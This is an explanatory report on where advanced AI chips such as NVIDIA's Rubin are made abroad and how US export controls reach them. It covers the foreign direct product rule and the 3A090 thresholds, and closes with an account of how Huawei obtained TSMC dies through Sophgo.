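# Export controls and national security risks of producing advanced AI chips in foreign facilities

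## Where are AI accelerators made, and what does each factory hold?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. American companies design most of the advanced ones, with California's NVIDIA far ahead of the rest, and factories abroad make them, chiefly in Taiwan. The United States government restricts who may receive these chips through laws called export controls, mainly out of concern about China. That concern extends beyond military uses. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists cyberattacks, biological weapons design and mass surveillance. Export controls are simplest to apply to goods that are made at home and shipped abroad. Accelerators are usually made abroad, so controlling them also involves the foreign factory, its staff and its host government.

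AI accelerators count as dual-use goods, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls them under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department controls weapons, and the technical data needed to make them, under a separate and generally stricter code, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

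Making chips at a foreign factory carries three kinds of risk. *Diversion* means that a chip reaches a user, place or use that its authorisation does not allow. It typically starts with a legitimate shipment to an approved buyer, and CNAS warns that neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department can reliably tell who holds the chips afterwards. *Access* covers what a person inside the site, or an intruder in its computers, can steal or alter. Khan (2021) argued in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* that outsourcing manufacture raises the risk of chips with back doors for a foreign government, and NVIDIA states in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) that weaker intellectual-property laws in some countries where it may manufacture make piracy more likely. *Supply* risk is the loss of the factory's output, either because a war, blockade or earthquake stops production or because the host government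 withholds the chips. The categories can overlap, since an employee who steals chips and sells them to a forbidden buyer uses access to divert them. They still call for different defences, because site security, for example, cannot prevent a blockade.

For a long time, chip companies normally made the chips they designed, and Intel built its business that way. Cost led to a split between "fabless" companies, which only design chips, and foundries, which manufacture chips designed by others. Khan observed that rising expense, economies of scale and the clustering of know-how leave room for only a few firms at the leading edge. GlobalFoundries, the largest operator of foundries in the United States, stopped competing at the leading edge in 2018. NVIDIA says that being fabless lets it avoid much of the cost and risk of owning plants and concentrate on design, but it therefore depends on foundries.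 Khan warned in 2021 that fabless firms cut off from foreign foundries in a crisis would lose the ability to produce the most advanced chips. That remains broadly true, although the Taiwanese foundry TSMC has since made wafers for NVIDIA in Arizona, an event the two companies marked in NVIDIA's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence*.

NVIDIA's Rubin processor illustrates the whole manufacturing route. It is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip first made for video games and now used for most AI work. NVIDIA sells it in racks called Vera Rubin, which also contain the general-purpose processor Vera. NVIDIA (2026) reported in November that volume shipments had begun in the third quarter.

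### Design files and photomasks

Engineers designing a chip such as NVIDIA's Rubin describe what it should do in a programming language for hardware, and software turns the description into a layout, a file that specifies the shape and position of every transistor and wire. To produce the layout, they need the foundry's process design kit, which sets out the rules and electrical behaviour of its manufacturing process. The designer's computers therefore hold some of the foundry's secrets as well as the designer's own. Some of the design work is done outside the United States. At the end of its 2026 fiscal year, NVIDIA had about 42,000 employees in 38 countries, 31,000 of them in research and development.

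When the layout is final, the designer sends it to the foundry, a step called tape-out. Colette Kress, NVIDIA's finance chief, told analysts in 2025 that Rubin and five companion chips were "in fab", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* (2025). By then TSMC had a complete copy of each chip's layout.

The foundry cannot print straight from that file. Each layer of the chip needs its own photomask, a plate carrying the layer's pattern, which a machine projects onto the silicon with light. The features are so small that the image blurs, so engineers first distort the pattern to make the blurred result come out right. This takes heavy calculation, called computational lithography, which TSMC does itself, partly with software from NVIDIA. TSMC's machines must therefore process the layout unencrypted, so encrypting it on the way to Taiwan protects it only until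 it arrives. A thief could use the layout to study how NVIDIA arranges its circuits. Printing a working copy elsewhere would be much harder, because the layout fits one foundry's process and a rival would have to redo much of it.

### Wafers and dies

Inside the plant, machines build the circuitry layer by layer on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Each rectangle cut from the finished wafer is a die. A process node is the generation of technology used to make a die. Node names such as "3nm" once referred to a real dimension but are now only labels, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The Vera Rubin platform uses TSMC's 5nm and 3nm nodes.

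Each Rubin processor has two dies, both "reticle-sized" according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPUs enter production*, which means that they fill the area a machine can print in one exposure. That area is at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. A wafer has room for roughly 60 whole dies of that size, enough for about 30 processors before the foundry discards the faulty dies. Plants move wafers in sealed carriers that hold 25. A full carrier would contain some 1,500 dies, enough (again before rejects) for the GPUs in ten of NVIDIA's largest racks.

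A wafer plant holds masks, finished and unfinished wafers, and process recipes, which are the settings for every machine at every step. The recipes belong to the foundry, and its customers do not normally see them. They are probably the most valuable thing on the site to a competing chipmaker, because they take years of trial to develop. A foundry can also lose control of dies without theft if it makes them for a customer who is acting for someone else, which is how Huawei obtained dies made by TSMC.

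Replacing TSMC is the harder problem. It has 75% of the foundry market, against 6% for Samsung of South Korea and 5% for SMIC, China's largest foundry, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026). Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, an analysis for the research firm IDC, expected TSMC to have 44% for the year of a wider market that also includes companies manufacturing their own designs. Neither figure covers accelerators alone, but TSMC's share of those is very likely higher than 75%, because they need the newest nodes and the foundry total includes many older, simpler chips. Samsung supplies some of NVIDIA's wafers, but TSMC makes Rubin and will also make its successor Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, according to the plans in TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026). TSMC is aiming for 165,000 wafers a month on its 3nm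 node, Zeng reports, and that capacity also serves phones and other products.

### Memory

An accelerator calculates faster than ordinary memory chips can deliver data. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, eases this problem with a stack of vertically connected memory dies placed right beside the processor dies. Rubin has places for eight stacks. Together they hold 288 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers* (2026).

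Three companies supply nearly all HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, after rounding. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64%. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean and make most of their HBM at home. Micron is American but relies heavily on Asia. Kim Hyun-il (2026) reported in the Korean newspaper Herald Business that Micron expects shipments from a new plant at Tongluo, Taiwan, by mid-2027, and extra HBM capacity from a packaging plant in Singapore in the first half of that year. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in June that all three companies had qualified to supply HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses.

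Memory plants hold their owners' recipes and the finished stacks. They do not need NVIDIA's processor layout, so a thief there would learn little about Rubin. But any accelerator designed around the same standard can use the stacks, so a company that cannot buy finished accelerators may still want the memory to build its own. Supply is the larger worry, because there are three makers and losing either Korean one would remove a third or more of the world's output.

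### Packaging, testing and keys

Packaging turns bare dies into a component that can go on a circuit board. It is a cheap last step for most chips, but it has become a bottleneck for accelerators because the processor dies and the HBM stacks need thousands of very fine connections between them. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), sets them side by side on a thin layer of wiring and mounts that layer on a larger base, the substrate. TSMC does much of the work itself and shares the rest with outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs), which package and test dies that a foundry has made. NVIDIA works with two OSATs on advanced packaging, SPIL of Taiwan and Amkor, an American company with plants mostly in Asia.

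Substrates come from other firms. Kinsus, in Taoyuan, Taiwan, has agreed to multiply the capacity it dedicates to NVIDIA by more than 3.5, but NVIDIA doesn't expect the added capacity until the third quarter of 2028. Even a well-funded customer would therefore need years to set up an alternative packaging chain.

A packaging plant holds loose dies, most of which have already passed a first electrical test, and the memory that goes with them. These parts are small and expensive. A bare die in a tray has no brand on it, and a customs officer could hardly tell it from a cheaper one. Some dies also fail during packaging, so a dishonest employee could claim that stolen dies were scrap.

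Testing happens twice, once on the wafer and again after packaging. KYEC, one of the Taiwanese partners that NVIDIA names, specialises in it. Testers need programs that exercise every part of the chip, and often special modes that expose its internal workings, so a test house can learn more about a design than an ordinary buyer can. Its machines also record which chips are good and which are bad, and anyone who can change those records can remove a good chip from the counted stock by marking it as bad.

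At some point during manufacture, a secret key is burned into each NVIDIA GPU, and a chain of digital certificates ties that key to the company, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of personal technical notes by ksayid. The key is used for attestation, which NVIDIA describes as cryptographic confirmation that hardware is authentic and unmodified. For NVIDIA's switch trays, which are networking equipment, a central service manages the root key and headquarters stores the next level down, but the authorities that sign individual devices' certificates are at the manufacturing facilities (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a related practice for BlueField-3, a network processor, whose own certificate is placed in write-protected memory during production.

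Those two products are not GPUs, so the arrangement for Rubin may differ. If it is similar, a person who controlled the signing equipment at one plant could make a counterfeit or altered part pass as genuine. An inventory check would not reveal this, because no chips would be missing. Checking a chip's identity remotely after delivery also requires trusting the factory that issued that identity.

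### Servers

The last factories put finished processors into computers. ASUS and others assemble the largest Vera Rubin system, a liquid-cooled rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors (ASUS, 2026). Before shipping a rack, ASUS fits the modules, checks the firmware (the built-in software that starts and manages the hardware), runs NVIDIA's diagnostics and stress-tests the rack. Analysts cited by TrendForce estimate the price at about $7.8 million a rack.

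Taiwanese companies, among them Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, also dominate this stage, but the plants are more scattered. NVIDIA counts 25 factory sites in Taiwan where Vera Rubin rack components come together. Across the platform's whole supply chain, NVIDIA (2026) reports more than 350 factories in 30 countries, with 150 partner companies in Taiwan alone. Many of those factories make cables, cooling parts or power supplies and never handle accelerators. The assemblers hold the chips a smuggler wants, because these are complete, tested and working, and need nothing further from TSMC or NVIDIA.

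In many cases, NVIDIA's direct customer is the server assembler, which sells the finished server on. NVIDIA estimated in its *Segment Information* that, for fiscal 2026, 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers based in the United States and Europe. The estimate classifies end customers by headquarters, so it does not show where the servers went. An assembler knows the delivery address but may not know what happens there afterwards.

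| Stage | Usual country | What is held there | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | United States, with engineers in other countries | Layout file; the foundry's process design kit | Access |
| Photomasks | Taiwan | Readable layout; mask sets | Access |
| Wafer fabrication | Taiwan | Process recipes; masks; wafers and dies | Supply |
| HBM | South Korea | Memory makers' recipes; finished stacks | Supply |
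| Packaging | Taiwan | Loose tested dies; HBM stacks; substrates | Diversion |
| Testing | Taiwan | Test programs and records; packaged chips; possibly identity keys | Access |
| Server assembly | Taiwan, with plants in many other countries | Finished accelerators; firmware; delivery details | Diversion |

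## How does United States law reach a chip made in another country?

The EAR apply to an NVIDIA processor even if it travels from TSMC's plant in Taiwan to a data centre in Japan without entering the United States. Sending the design to the factory counts as an export. The finished chip then comes under the EAR because TSMC used American technology to make it. Anyone who later moves the chip to another country or transfers it to a new holder may need a licence from BIS.

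An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. Whether it needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what, according to *Export Control Rules on Foreign Made Goods to Be Amended*, a trade notice from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

### Sending the design abroad

The EAR cover information as well as goods. Information needed to develop or produce a listed product counts as "technology", and this includes the layout of an accelerator. Sending goods or technology out of the United States by any means is an export. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS has long counted making software available for download abroad as an export, along with shipping hardware. So NVIDIA exports technology when it uploads Rubin's layout from California to TSMC's computers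 abroad.

Whether a chip or its technology needs a licence depends largely on the destination. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Group D:1 covers countries that raise national-security concerns, D:4 covers those that raise concerns about missiles, and D:5 covers those under an American arms embargo, including China. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips and their technology going to those three groups and to five more countries that BIS considers prone to diversion. Taiwan and South Korea are not among these countries, so this control alone does not require NVIDIA to get a licence before sending a layout to TSMC. Other entries may still apply to particular technology, and some named companies need a licence wherever they are.

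A plant in Malaysia is in a different position, because Malaysia is one of the five. An American designer would need a licence or an exception to send production files to a Malaysian-owned factory there. BIS consults the departments of State, Defense and Energy on licence applications and can attach conditions, which in principle could limit a licence to a single building or a named group of staff. The technology licence is therefore one of the few points where the US government can set terms for a foreign factory before production starts.

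Some chip layouts are never in the United States. For example, one of NVIDIA's teams abroad might finish a design and send it straight to Taiwan, which would not be an export from the United States. The foreign direct product rule covers most of these transfers because it applies to technology as well as to chips.

### The foreign direct product rule

A foreign direct product rule brings a foreign-made item under the EAR because someone used American technology or equipment to make it. BIS has written several of these rules for different goods, and BIS (2022) gathered them into section 734.9 of the regulations. The rule for accelerators is paragraph (h). As worded in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), it covers only items that meet both a product test and a destination test.

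The product test begins with the kind of item. It must be an advanced chip, a computer or circuit board containing one, or the technology for making them. The item must also have an American link, and either of two links is enough:

- The item is the "direct product", meaning the immediate result, of American-controlled technology or software. A chip that engineers laid out with American design software would normally qualify.
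- A plant outside the United States produced the item, and the plant or a "major component" of it is itself the direct product of American technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including test equipment.

The second link is extremely broad. If TSMC etches Rubin's wafers on a machine from Lam Research, a Californian company, that one machine is enough to establish the link, even if Lam built it in Asia, because the test depends on the technology behind the machine. The technology and software that count fall under 27 entries on the American control list, some of which cover quite ordinary chipmaking know-how. It would be hard to find an advanced plant that uses none of it.

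A chip can come under the EAR even if it contains nothing American. The EAR's older *de minimis* rule generally doesn't cover a foreign product if American content makes up less than 25% of its value. The foreign direct product rule has no such minimum. A memory stack that SK Hynix makes in South Korea from Korean dies can come under the EAR because of the tools used in the plant.

The destination test once excluded many foreign-made chips but now excludes very few. When BIS introduced the advanced computing rule in October 2022, it covered foreign-made chips bound for China, according to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS later added more countries, and in January 2025 it extended the rule to chips bound for anywhere in the world. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception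 Eligibility* (2026) dates that change to the last days of the Biden administration. An exporter now meets the test by knowing that the chip is bound for any destination. By comparison, the product rule for spacecraft technology covers only goods bound for embargoed countries and a few others, according to BIS's copy of section 734.9.

That extension came in the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to ration AI chips among countries. The Trump administration declined to enforce the plan and has now formally rescinded it, but the product rule keeps its worldwide scope. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls it a major development that BIS kept this scope while removing most of the surrounding provisions.

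The destination test also covers designs, specifically technology that a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country has developed for making a mask, wafer or die. If a Chinese company designs a chip with American software and sends the file to TSMC in Taiwan, the file itself can be subject to the EAR before TSMC makes any chips.

A company far down the supply chain may not know which machines made a chip. The EAR therefore include a model certificate, reproduced by CustomsMobile, in which an official of the supplying company attests that the goods fall under one or more product rules. The certificate's reliability depends on what the signer knows, but a server assembler that receives one cannot claim it was never told that American law applied.

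### Which chips count

BIS gives every item on its control list a code. Entry 3A090 covers high-performance chips, with the most powerful in paragraph "a", a weaker tier in "b", and high-bandwidth memory in "c". Entry 4A090 covers computers, circuit boards and components that contain such chips, including a Taiwanese server with an H100. Some other entries have ".z" paragraphs for products that are listed for another reason, such as encryption, but perform at the same level.

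A processor's place in 3A090 depends mainly on two numbers, which BIS brought in when it revised the entry in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). One is total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation, the basic step of neural-network arithmetic, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. With the factor of 2, the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. Bit length is the length of the numbers in bits. Chips can usually do twice as many calculations if the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by bit length stops a designer from changing the score by quoting a different format. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts.

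The other number is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The area is in square millimetres and includes only logic dies with the three-dimensional transistors of modern process nodes.

NVIDIA's H100, a 2022 accelerator that newer models have long since overtaken, makes a convenient example. With 8-bit numbers it can perform about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. The thresholds from October 2023 are these:

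| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The H100 has more than three times the threshold values for both total processing performance (4,800) and performance density (5.92). Neither Morrison Foerster nor Holland & Knight lists new thresholds among the main changes of November 2026.

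The density limit is nearly redundant for a very large die, since a die of 811 square millimetres reaches both limits at once, but it catches small chips. BIS added it, in words quoted by the National Law Review, to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". If an H100 were cut into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 limit, but its density would still be 19.4, so all four would fall under 3A090.a.

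Designers can still make chips that fall just below the thresholds. NVIDIA made the H20 for the Chinese market with a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Its die is the size of the H100's, which gives it a density of 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold. Neither measure includes memory, where the H20 was strong, although running a large model often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. The US government eventually required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 by writing to NVIDIA directly.

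BIS also makes an exception for chips that reach the performance limits but are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as powerful gaming cards. Under the January 2025 text, a seller can send some of these even to China if it notifies BIS at least 25 days ahead and supplies the chip's TPP, density and memory bandwidth, plus evidence of how it is marketed. Sellers cannot use this exception for an accelerator such as Rubin.

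### Moving the chip onward

Once a chip is subject to the EAR, it remains subject to the EAR as it moves. A *reexport* is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An *in-country transfer* is a change of user or use within one foreign country. For example, TSMC makes an in-country transfer when it passes Rubin dies to SPIL for packaging in Taiwan, and a Taiwanese assembler makes a reexport when it then sends the finished rack to Germany.

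Neither of those two moves would ordinarily need a licence based on destination. Sending the rack to a Malaysian company in Malaysia would, and a Taiwanese assembler with no office in America could have to apply for it. Assemblers like this one bear most of the practical burden of the product rule. Foundries bear some too, because BIS presumes that certain advanced dies are restricted accelerators until the foundry can show otherwise.

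A chip can need a new licence without being moved. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer. The party in possession of the chip needs authorisation for that change, even if it is a data-centre operator that had no part in importing the hardware.

Exports that require a licence can still be approved. Since January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS has considered applications to sell chips of roughly the H200's class to China case by case. An outside laboratory has to examine the chips before they leave the United States, so a chip that TSMC made in Taiwan may have to be shipped to the United States before it can lawfully be sold in China.

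### The headquarters test

A Chinese company could get around rules based only on destination by having a subsidiary in Japan, where advanced chips need no destination licence, buy them. BIS responded with section 744.23(a)(3), which requires a licence to supply advanced chips or servers for any entity whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the entity itself is located. The requirement began on 17 November 2023.

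It then became unclear whether the headquarters test still applied to the most powerful chips, classified as ".a" items. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for these chips from section 744.23 to section 742.6 in January 2025, making it part of a worldwide licence requirement. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements. An exporter could reasonably wonder whether this had also ended the headquarters test for ".a" chips. If it had, a Chinese subsidiary in Japan would have needed a licence for the weaker ".b" chips, which had stayed in section 744.23, but not for the more powerful ".a" chips.

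BIS answered that the test had applied throughout. The test predated the Diffusion Rule, so the policy of non-enforcement covered only buyers without a Chinese or other D:5 parent. The agency also told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice.

That assurance is somewhat hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing had changed. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Trump administration officials disagreed over whether there had ever been a gap, and suggested that Chinese firms might have used it to buy NVIDIA's Blackwell chips without licences. BIS's legal reading is plausible, but the agency moved a central requirement into a rule that it then said it would not enforce, and took a year to publish an answer to the question this raised. Some sellers may well have acted in good faith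 on the other reading.

The November 2026 rule started a second argument, over the words "for an entity". According to Holland & Knight, BIS says in the preamble that the phrase has always covered more than the company that takes delivery. BIS reads it to include a Chinese company that buys the chips indirectly, and one that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises anyone who broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

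The word "for" can fairly be read to cover an indirect purchaser of the chips. It is harder to extend it to a remote user. Wiley Rein notes that BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) therefore mocks the agency for discovering a prohibition that had supposedly existed since 2023. The question will matter less in future because the new rule separately requires a licence for data centres that supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s, which agrees with the calculation above.

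On either reading, the test works only if the seller knows who the ultimate parent is. A seller can easily identify the parent of a subsidiary that shares its name, but not easily that of a shell company with a local director and hidden funding. The legal definition of a parent doesn't help the seller find it.

### License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing

A licence requirement that covers technology, dies and finished chips could halt production if every transfer between factories needed separate approval. License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) is meant to prevent this. A licence exception lets a company that meets its conditions proceed without applying for a licence.

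In the January 2025 text, the ACM exception lets a company send controlled chips, software and technology to a private firm for development, for production, or for storage before delivery to the final user. It would cover a layout file sent to a packaging plant, the dies that follow, and the finished processors in a warehouse. The end products must be for customers outside Macau and the D:5 countries, unless BIS has authorised otherwise. A company cannot use the exception for a factory in those places, or for one elsewhere if the ultimate consignee has its headquarters or parent in one of them. A firm controlled by a foreign government is also ineligible, which would rule out a state-run foundry even in a friendly country.

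ACM was needed more widely when BIS wrote it. The Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to send advanced chip technology almost anywhere, including Taiwan, so without an exception NVIDIA would have had to apply before sending each new design to TSMC. That worldwide requirement is gone. Morrison Foerster reports that ACM remains, and its main use now is probably for factories in places where exports still need a destination-based licence, such as Malaysia or Thailand.

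The condition most relevant to a factory's security is a short paragraph headed "Accounting". Companies that use ACM must keep a system that accounts for the number of controlled items entering and leaving each facility, and must update the records at least every six months. These counts can reveal theft, but the requirement is loose. The exception does not spell out how to treat dies that fail a test, so false scrap records could go unnoticed, and it does not provide for an outside inspector. A thief who took a carrier of Rubin wafers just after one update could have it in another country long before the next, so a company could meet the condition and still learn of the loss too late to recover anything.

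### The objection to extraterritorial control

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States regulate a Taiwanese company's sale of a chip made in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia, even if the chip has never been in America. The rule applies because the factory uses a machine made with American technology, even if the company bought that machine years ago. Taiwan's government also regulates the country's trade, but that doesn't exempt the sale from the American rule.

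In its December 2024 rule, BIS defends its product rules on the grounds that they target particular combinations of items, destinations, users and uses, rather than everything that involves American technology. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it restrict items that could add significantly to another country's military potential. The argument that the rules are targeted has some merit, since most chips fall well short of the 3A090 thresholds and most sales of chips above them need no licence.

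However, the defence was stronger when BIS made it. A month later, the agency extended the advanced computing rule to every destination, so a chip's destination now affects only whether its sale requires a licence, not whether the chip is subject to American law. BIS can therefore change which sales require a licence without changing which chips the law covers, as it did when it added five countries in November 2026. A foreign manufacturer has to plan for the sales that Washington might restrict next year as well as those it restricts today.

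BIS's legal authority is also less secure when it regulates services rather than goods. WilmerHale notes that the agency had backed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over cloud access to chips. Congress did not pass the bill, and BIS issued the November rule anyway. A court that ruled against BIS on remote access would not necessarily overturn the rule for physical chips, which rests on the agency's more familiar power to control items.

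A separate worry is that such controls may not last. Nagpal argues in *Decoding the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR)* that they depend on the dominance of American technology companies. Under the product test, paragraph (h) would not apply if a plant had no essential equipment derived from American technology and the chip's designers used no American software. Heavy use of the rule also gives foreign companies a reason to look for other suppliers.

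TSMC is unlikely to escape the rule soon. It would have to replace every essential American-derived machine, because keeping even one leaves the plant subject to the rule, and then requalify its most advanced processes on the substitutes. Even then, it would still be making chips for American designers who use American software. This dependence also lets Washington enforce the rule. American inspectors have no general right to enter a plant in Taiwan, but the Commerce Department can cut a company off from American machines, spare parts and software by placing it on the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that need special licences. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter licensing. Allied governments can also impose their own controls, which reduces the need to base controls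 on American content.

The rule is harder to apply in China. It covers accelerators that SMIC makes in Shanghai if any essential machine in the plant derives from American technology. But SMIC is already under heavy American restrictions, so the threat of more deters it less. The Chinese government is also paying Chinese toolmakers to replace the remaining foreign machines, and each replacement brings a Chinese plant closer to falling outside the rule.

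## How did Huawei obtain AI dies made by TSMC?

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI accelerators, obtained between two and three million dies from TSMC after US rules had cut it off from the foundry. Another Chinese company, Sophgo, ordered chips of the same design, and TSMC made and shipped them as ordinary business.

### The orders and the discovery

The Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List on 16 May 2019 (notice cited in Allen and Goldston, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, 2025). TSMC kept working for Huawei until Washington tightened the rules. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, it made the main die of Huawei's original Ascend 910 accelerator from 2019 until September 2020. TSMC says it has supplied nothing to Huawei since then.

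Sophgo, which was not on the list, designs chips and has ties to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining machines. TSMC made Sophgo's dies on its 7nm process. According to industry sources cited by TrendForce, a third party orders the chips and has them shipped to China, where another firm packages them into AI processors. If that is right, TSMC never handled the finished accelerator, whose stacks of high-bandwidth memory would have made its purpose obvious.

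Public accounts do not date the individual orders. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, dates the purchases to 2024, while Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* dates them to 2023 to 2025. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in October 2024, so the most likely years are 2023 and 2024.

The arrangement came to light when TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, opened Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die. Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* reports that TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments and suspended shipments to Sophgo, whose chip matched the one in the 910B. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

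Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* doubted the innocent explanation that Huawei was using up dies it had bought before the 2020 cut-off, because old stock seemed unlikely to support sales of more than half a million processors in 2024. The match with Sophgo's order made that explanation less likely still. However, the American Enterprise Institute wrote in April 2026 that Huawei had imported its TSMC wafers before American sanctions took effect, which conflicts with the other accounts unless it refers to a later set of sanctions.

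In November 2024, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips of 7nm or better that could be used for AI. The department added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025, the same month BIS issued a due-diligence rule for foundries. TSMC also dropped a Singaporean customer, PowerAIR, after an internal investigation raised concerns about export controls.

### How many dies, and how many accelerators?

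The lowest of the main estimates comes from *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Unnamed government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. A month later, Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that the figure was nearly 3 million. *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe* (Freifeld, 2025) reports his estimate but does not explain his method. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 2.9 million, citing its model of the data-centre industry, and valued the wafers at about $500 million (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*).

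These figures are compatible, since "more than 2 million" sets no upper limit. They may not be independent, though, and neither TSMC nor the US government has published a count.

The Ascend 910B uses one of these dies and the newer 910C uses two. Two million dies would be enough for a million 910Cs, but CSIS's industry sources said only about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, which leaves 750,000. Patel and colleagues convert their figure of 2.9 million dies into 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. This assumes that no dies are lost in packaging (800,000 + 2 × 1,050,000 = 2.9 million), so it is better read as an upper limit.

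For Huawei this was an enormous supply. Each die measures about 666 square millimetres, and CSIS estimates that a wafer holds roughly 80 of them. At SMIC, Huawei's Chinese foundry, only about 16 of the 80 came out fully functional. SMIC was then processing some 20,000 7nm wafers a month, so it would have needed the following time to match the TSMC dies, with no capacity left for phone chips or other customers:

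2,900,000 ÷ (16 × 20,000) ≈ 9 months

The lower figure of 2 million dies gives about six months. The Financial Times reported a yield of 40% rather than 20%, which would halve both results, but CSIS's sources rejected the 40% figure.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates Huawei's output at 507,000 accelerators in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, including both those with TSMC dies and those with SMIC dies. Most of the 2024 units were 910Bs, and 653,000 of the 2025 units were 910Cs. The two years' production therefore contained about 2 million dies, and the TSMC stock could in principle have supplied nearly all of them. AEI says that most of the 2025 accelerators used dies from that stock.

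That stock is running out, if it has not already gone. Patel and colleagues expected it to last until about the middle of 2026, and Epoch AI's model projects that Huawei will use up the rest during the year. AEI reports that Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million domestically made dies, well below the number it got from TSMC. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million accelerators for the year is hard to reconcile with that target because it implies more domestic dies. Huawei has also switched to smaller dies. Its Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose this size because SMIC produces too many faulty large ones.

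Besides dies, Huawei needed high-bandwidth memory for its AI chips. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese buyers had accumulated 13 million stacks of it, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. The buyers got most of this memory from Samsung before American controls on memory took full effect at the end of 2024. Since then, the supply of memory has become a tighter limit on Huawei's production than the supply of dies.

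The dies mattered more to Huawei than to the global balance of computing power. CSIS cites a reported evaluation in which a 910C delivered about 60% of an NVIDIA H100's performance in running AI models, and it did worse in training them. At 60%, 750,000 910Cs would be equivalent to about 450,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA will ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026 alone.

### What the foundry could see

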